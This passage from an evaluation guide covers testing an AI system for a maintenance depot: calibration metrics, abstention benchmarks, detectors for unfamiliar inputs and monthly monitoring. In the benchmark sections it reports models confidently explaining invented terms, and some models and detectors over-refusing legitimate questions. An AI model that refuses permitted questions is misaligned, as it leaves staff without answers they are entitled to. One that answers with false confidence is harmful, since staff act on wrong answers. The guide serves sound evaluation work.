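The verdict could read, "The model is approved for questions about this depot's fault reports, with the current glossary and software. It is not approved for handover notes. Staff will continue to handle parts requests until a larger test is complete." A simple threshold on the overall score of 84% would have approved the handover notes too.

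The result may not hold at a second depot. The interval applies only to other items from the first depot, and testing more of those items wouldn't show how much depots differ. Cai and colleagues cite a well-known failure of this kind, a sepsis warning model used in hundreds of US hospitals that performed "substantially worse" in practice than its vendor had claimed.

Buyers should ask a vendor with results from ten sites for all ten scores instead of the average. A second depot can reuse the first depot's marking rules and its questions on published abbreviations, but it needs new questions for its own terms, procedures and export formats. If "serviceable" means something different there, it also needs a new glossary before it runs those questions.

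## Confidence, abstention and monitoring in use

Even a system that passes its test will give some wrong answers in use. Those errors do less damage if the system signals doubt, because someone can check before acting. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. One shows low confidence in its errors, so staff know which answers to check, while the other sounds equally sure of every answer, so staff have to check them all or accept the errors. The paper found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a buyer who wants these figures will usually have to measure them.

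### When asking is cheaper than answering

Suppose a supervisor at the maintenance depot needs 15 minutes to answer a question from the system. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, c the cost of an error and a the cost of a question, asking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c > a, or p < 1 − a/c.

Asking a question takes a quarter of an hour, while misreading "serviceable" delays the depot by 20 hours, so the system should ask unless it is at least 98.75% likely to be right (1 − 0.25/20). Misreading an ordinary abbreviation causes a delay of only half an hour, so the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A single confidence threshold for the whole depot would produce either needless questions about abbreviations or risky guesses about parts.

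### Items that have no answer

To find out whether a system asks when it should, testers need items that it cannot answer from its input. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, covers six reasons for this, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists. Here they are with invented depot items:

| Reason | Depot item |
|---|---|
| Missing premise | "When is the pump's next inspection due?", without the date of the last one |
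| Answer unknown to anyone | "Which pump will fail first next year?" |
| False premise | "Why did aircraft 318 fail its June inspection?", when it passed |
| Ambiguous request | "Move the pump to bay 7", when the store has two pumps |
| Answer changed since training | "What is the torque setting?", without the revised table |
| Matter of opinion | "Which supplier is the most pleasant to deal with?" |

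Undefined terms need their own test items. Some items can use a real local term without its definition, and others can use an invented term. The depot writes AWP for "awaiting parts", so a tester could invent AWC and ask, "Aircraft 312 has been AWC for 14 days. What does it need?" A system that replies "a certificate" or "a crew" has guessed. A mechanic should first confirm that AWC means nothing at the depot. A matching item that uses AWP and defines it will catch systems that question a term even when its definition is given.

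Graders also need a rule for what counts as abstaining. The rubric in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reply that points out that the request is unclear, but not a single direct answer without a disclaimer. It doesn't assess whether the reply is useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for teaching generic refusals or follow-up questions without checking their quality. The depot should count questions like "What does AWC stand for?", which let the work continue, separately from refusals like "I can't help with that".

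### Calibration error

Testers can gauge a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, a figure it states when asked, or hedges in its reply. These measures can differ, so testers should use the one that staff or software will rely on. Answers given with 80% confidence by that measure should be right 80% of the time.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a system is from this. Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighted by group size:

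ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose the depot's 200 shorthand items, of which the system gets 148 right, divide as follows:

| Items | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 91 | 91% | 4 |
| 50 | 80% | 39 | 78% | 2 |
| 50 | 60% | 18 | 36% | 24 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 24 = 8.5 points. Most of it comes from the last group, where the system's confidence is lower than usual but still far too high.

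ECE depends on how testers group the answers, and a system can score perfectly on it without helping anyone find errors. For example, a system that gave every answer a confidence of 74% would have an ECE of zero here. A perfect *Brier score* is harder to get. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, and one at 60% adds 0.36. If every item had its group's average confidence, the depot's system would score 0.157 and the system with constant confidence would score 0.192.

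Good calibration on familiar items may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. If unfamiliar wording makes items harder for a model, its confidence will probably fall by less than its accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give better confidence estimates, improved calibration on two shifted test sets but still describes out-of-distribution calibration as challenging. The depot should therefore report ECE separately for plain language and shorthand.

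### Coverage and selective accuracy

Suppose the depot's system abstains whenever its confidence is below 70%. It abstains on 50 of the 200 items, and it would have got 32 of those 50 wrong. It answers the other 150 and gets 130 right. Its *coverage*, the share of items it answers, is 150/200 = 75%. Its *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are right, is 130/150 ≈ 86.7%.

| Answers when confidence is | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers | Right answers given up |
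|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 100% | 74.0% | 52 | 0 |
| At least 70% | 75% | 86.7% | 20 | 18 |
| At least 90% | 50% | 91.0% | 9 | 57 |

The 70% threshold turns 32 errors and 18 right answers into 50 questions for staff. This is worth it if a question costs less than 64% (32/50) as much as an error. Raising the threshold to 90% prevents 11 more errors but gives up 39 more right answers, which makes sense only if errors cost much more than questions. As with the data format, the depot should choose the threshold on one batch of items and measure its effect on another.

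An ordinary accuracy score would rate the abstaining system lower, because it gets 130 of 200 items right (65%) instead of 148 (74%). *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing in this way, and its own score penalises wrong guesses. Abstaining raises the depot's result from 48 to 55 under a score that subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right.

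### Overconfidence after medical training

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* also compares the calibration of its 8-billion-parameter general and medical models. The medical model was overconfident both when choosing a definition and when identifying jargon. Its accuracy fell short of its confidence most clearly when its confidence was high. The general model's confidence stayed closer to its accuracy.

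The medical model was slightly less accurate than the general one on the first task and clearly less accurate on the second, and it was also more confident in its mistakes. For jargon-identification items that only one of the two models got wrong, the researchers measured how strongly that model preferred the wrong option. The average margin, on a logarithmic scale, was 3.04 for the medical model and 1.64 for the general one. With two options, these margins correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 84% for the wrong answer. A 90% confidence threshold would therefore block an error at the general model's average margin but let through one at the medical model's.

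The cause may be particular to this medical model, since other specialised models give mixed results. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measures how often models answer questions about invented terms from their own fields as if the terms were real. MedGemma did so 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it builds on. But BioMistral did worse than its general counterpart (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal model (90% against 64%).

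### Do current models notice unfamiliar terms?

For the full benchmark, Jung and Gonen made 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. "Entermolecule chemistry", for example, comes from "enteric", "macromolecule" and "nuclear chemistry". They kept only those with no match in the 3.4 billion documents of Dolma. They then asked either whether a term existed or a question that took its existence for granted, such as what it meant. The table shows how often models treated invented terms as real:

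| Model | Asked whether the term exists (%) | Asked what it means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 |

Most of these models could usually recognise an invented term when the question suggested it might not be real, but when the question didn't, several often explained the term as if it were real. People at work nearly always assume the terms in their requests are real, so a site should test models with ordinary requests rather than by asking "Do you know this term?"

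Qwen had low figures, but it also declined more questions about common, real concepts than most of the other models did. Some of the high figures probably overstate how often models were wrong. For example, a model that explained the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole would count as wrong, although a doctor might well guess the same. Abstention on invented concepts is still informative about abstention on real but rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common concepts.

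A reply that declines to answer can still contain false information about related matters. Jung and Gonen found this in 11 of the 64 abstaining replies they read.

Questions can also make no sense even though every term in them is real. BullshitBench has 100 such questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. In early 2026 results reported by Arena, a site that compares language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and GPT-4o-mini 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Such large differences between models of similar general strength suggest that developers can train models to reject nonsensical questions.

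More reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and that a careful system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem. On BullshitBench, reasoning lowered detection for several model families. In PhantomBench, however, GPT-OSS 20B explained fewer invented terms at medium reasoning effort than at low effort (41% against 55%). Supplying documents doesn't solve the problem either, and *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that even leading models have trouble refusing selectively when those documents are flawed.

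When asked for a probability, the best models do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human test-taker. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. On the unknowable questions, strong models usually stated about 25%, as for a blind guess among four options, but were right far more often. This underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence.

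The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the factual questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For two versions of Gemini 4, this rate was only 4%. A low rate doesn't imply high accuracy, since a model that declined every question would score 0%, and the small LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate (8%). The questions concern public facts, so the results show how readily a model guesses in general, not whether it will notice a depot's private terms.

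### Four ways to flag unfamiliar inputs

If a model doesn't reliably ask about unfamiliar inputs, other software can try to flag them:

| Signal | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide | Confident errors |
| Distance from known inputs | A model that turns text into vectors, and a sample of familiar inputs | Ordinary words with a local meaning |
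| Disagreement between repeated answers | Several runs per input | Errors that occur in every run |
| Internal activations | Access to the model's internals, and usually a second trained component | Inputs that resemble familiar ones inside the model |

*Token probability.* The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Long answers would always look doubtful by this measure, so testers take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 0.3645^(1/4) ≈ 0.78.

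A distance check converts inputs into vectors and measures how far a new input lies from the average of familiar ones. Mahalanobis distance, a common version, gives more weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary little. The check doesn't need the language model's answer, so it can run before the model generates one.

Disagreement can be measured by having the system answer the same input several times, with a low share of matching answers treated as a warning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) develops an agreement-based method that needs no answer key. When the method was transferred from one group of languages to another, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Its mathematical guarantee doesn't hold under such a shift, so a site would still have to check the method on local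 items.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs inside reasoning models of whether a problem was solvable, even when the models failed to abstain. This is one reason to examine activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Shaheen and Mendelson use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses these numbers as a few active features per layer. Using only in-scope texts, they count how often features in one layer occur with features in the next. A new text with improbable combinations of features gets a high anomaly score.

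### Hits and false alarms

A detector's *hit rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that many older models were worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs and that pretrained transformers did better.

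Shaheen and Mendelson compared their method with a *likelihood ratio*, which contrasts the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its original version assign to a text. These are the results for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, with the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of out-of-scope inputs:

| In scope and out of scope | Activations: AUROC | Activations: false alarms | Likelihood ratio: AUROC | Likelihood ratio: false alarms |
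|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 0.92 | 62% | 0.998 | 0.7% |
| Requests for music and for restaurant bookings, among others | 0.97 | 15% | 0.97 | 15% |
| News on one topic and on three others | 0.88–0.98 | 3–51% | 0.73–0.82 | 67–80% |
| 150 kinds of assistant request and requests outside them | 0.74 | 83% | 0.87 | 56% |

No method was best in every setting, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Some misses were reasonable. For example, when business news was in scope and technology news was out of scope, a detector let through a technology story about Intel's profits.

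False alarms matter more when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 50 of the depot's 1,000 monthly inputs are unfamiliar. It would flag 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 familiar inputs, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct.

The system may still answer an input correctly when the input is rightly flagged as unfamiliar. If it gets 74% of unfamiliar inputs right, it will probably answer about 30 of those 40 correctly. In the typo tests by Suresh and colleagues, GPT-5-thinking-nano still answered most questions correctly, but its score fell. Its reasoning mostly showed that it had detected the typos, so detecting a problem didn't always prevent an error. A term like "serviceable" is more dangerous, because it looks entirely familiar and produces a wrong answer.

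Testers should therefore measure how well a detector flags unfamiliar inputs and, separately, how well it flags wrong answers, and use the second result to decide what staff should check. Combining signals may help, because Suresh and colleagues' activation-based score had a correlation below 0.09 with both Mahalanobis distance and a measure based on token probabilities, so the three evidently respond to different things.

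### Monitoring the system at work

The test covers the inputs of one period, and these will change with new equipment, procedures and habits. The most dependable check is for experts to mark a random sample of real answers each month. If accuracy is about 88%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of roughly ±6 points, and three months' samples combined have a margin of about ±4. Experts should also review flagged and low-confidence answers, but keep those results separate from the random sample. Flagged answers contain more errors than usual, so including them would make the system look worse than it is.

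Simple software can detect new terms and layouts. One program lists every string that appears in neither the glossary nor earlier inputs, and a mechanic sorts the list into typos, new abbreviations and new parts. The program can't detect old words with new meanings, so reviewers have to look for those. Another program checks each file before the model receives it. For the depot's stock list, it could require five values per row, five digits in the part number and a valid date. It would then reject the row in which an unquoted comma had pushed the quantity into the wrong column.

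Shaheen and Mendelson warn that a detector may wrongly reject more requests from some groups of users than from others. If the night shift uses more shorthand, it may get more refusals, and an overall refusal rate would not show the difference. The depot should track abstentions and flags by team.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Expert marking is slow, but the depot can estimate accuracy from the system's own output. The simplest estimate is average confidence, which equals accuracy if the system is well calibrated. In the depot's example, true accuracy falls from 90% to 74% but average confidence is 82.5%, so the estimate would miss about half of the fall. The depot could correct the confidence figures using marked items, but the correction would hold only while new inputs resembled those items.

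Agreement between repeated answers is no safer as an estimate, because it can't reveal an error that occurs in every run.

Estimates calculated only from a system's inputs and outputs can't detect when a correct answer becomes outdated, however good the formula. Suppose the manufacturer revises a torque table overnight and the system never receives the new one. The questions, answers, confidence and agreement will look exactly as they did the day before, but answers that were right are now wrong. Such estimates can therefore prompt an expert review but not replace it.

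### When to test again

Some events justify a new test without waiting for the monthly figures:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| Model update | The fixed core of the test, including calibration and unanswerable items |
| New site or team | New items from that site or team |
| Changed form, export or log syntax | The format items and the check on the converter |
| Revised procedure or glossary | The items that depend on it, after experts update the answers |
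| Lasting rise in unknown terms, abstentions or errors | A fresh sample of recent inputs |

A new model also needs a new confidence threshold, because its answers with a stated confidence of 80% may be right more or less often than the old model's. Providers may change a hosted model or its file handling without the depot noticing, so the depot could run the same 50 items every week to detect such changes. If 4% of the answers usually differ from the previous week's and one week 20% do, something has probably changed, even if the score is the same.
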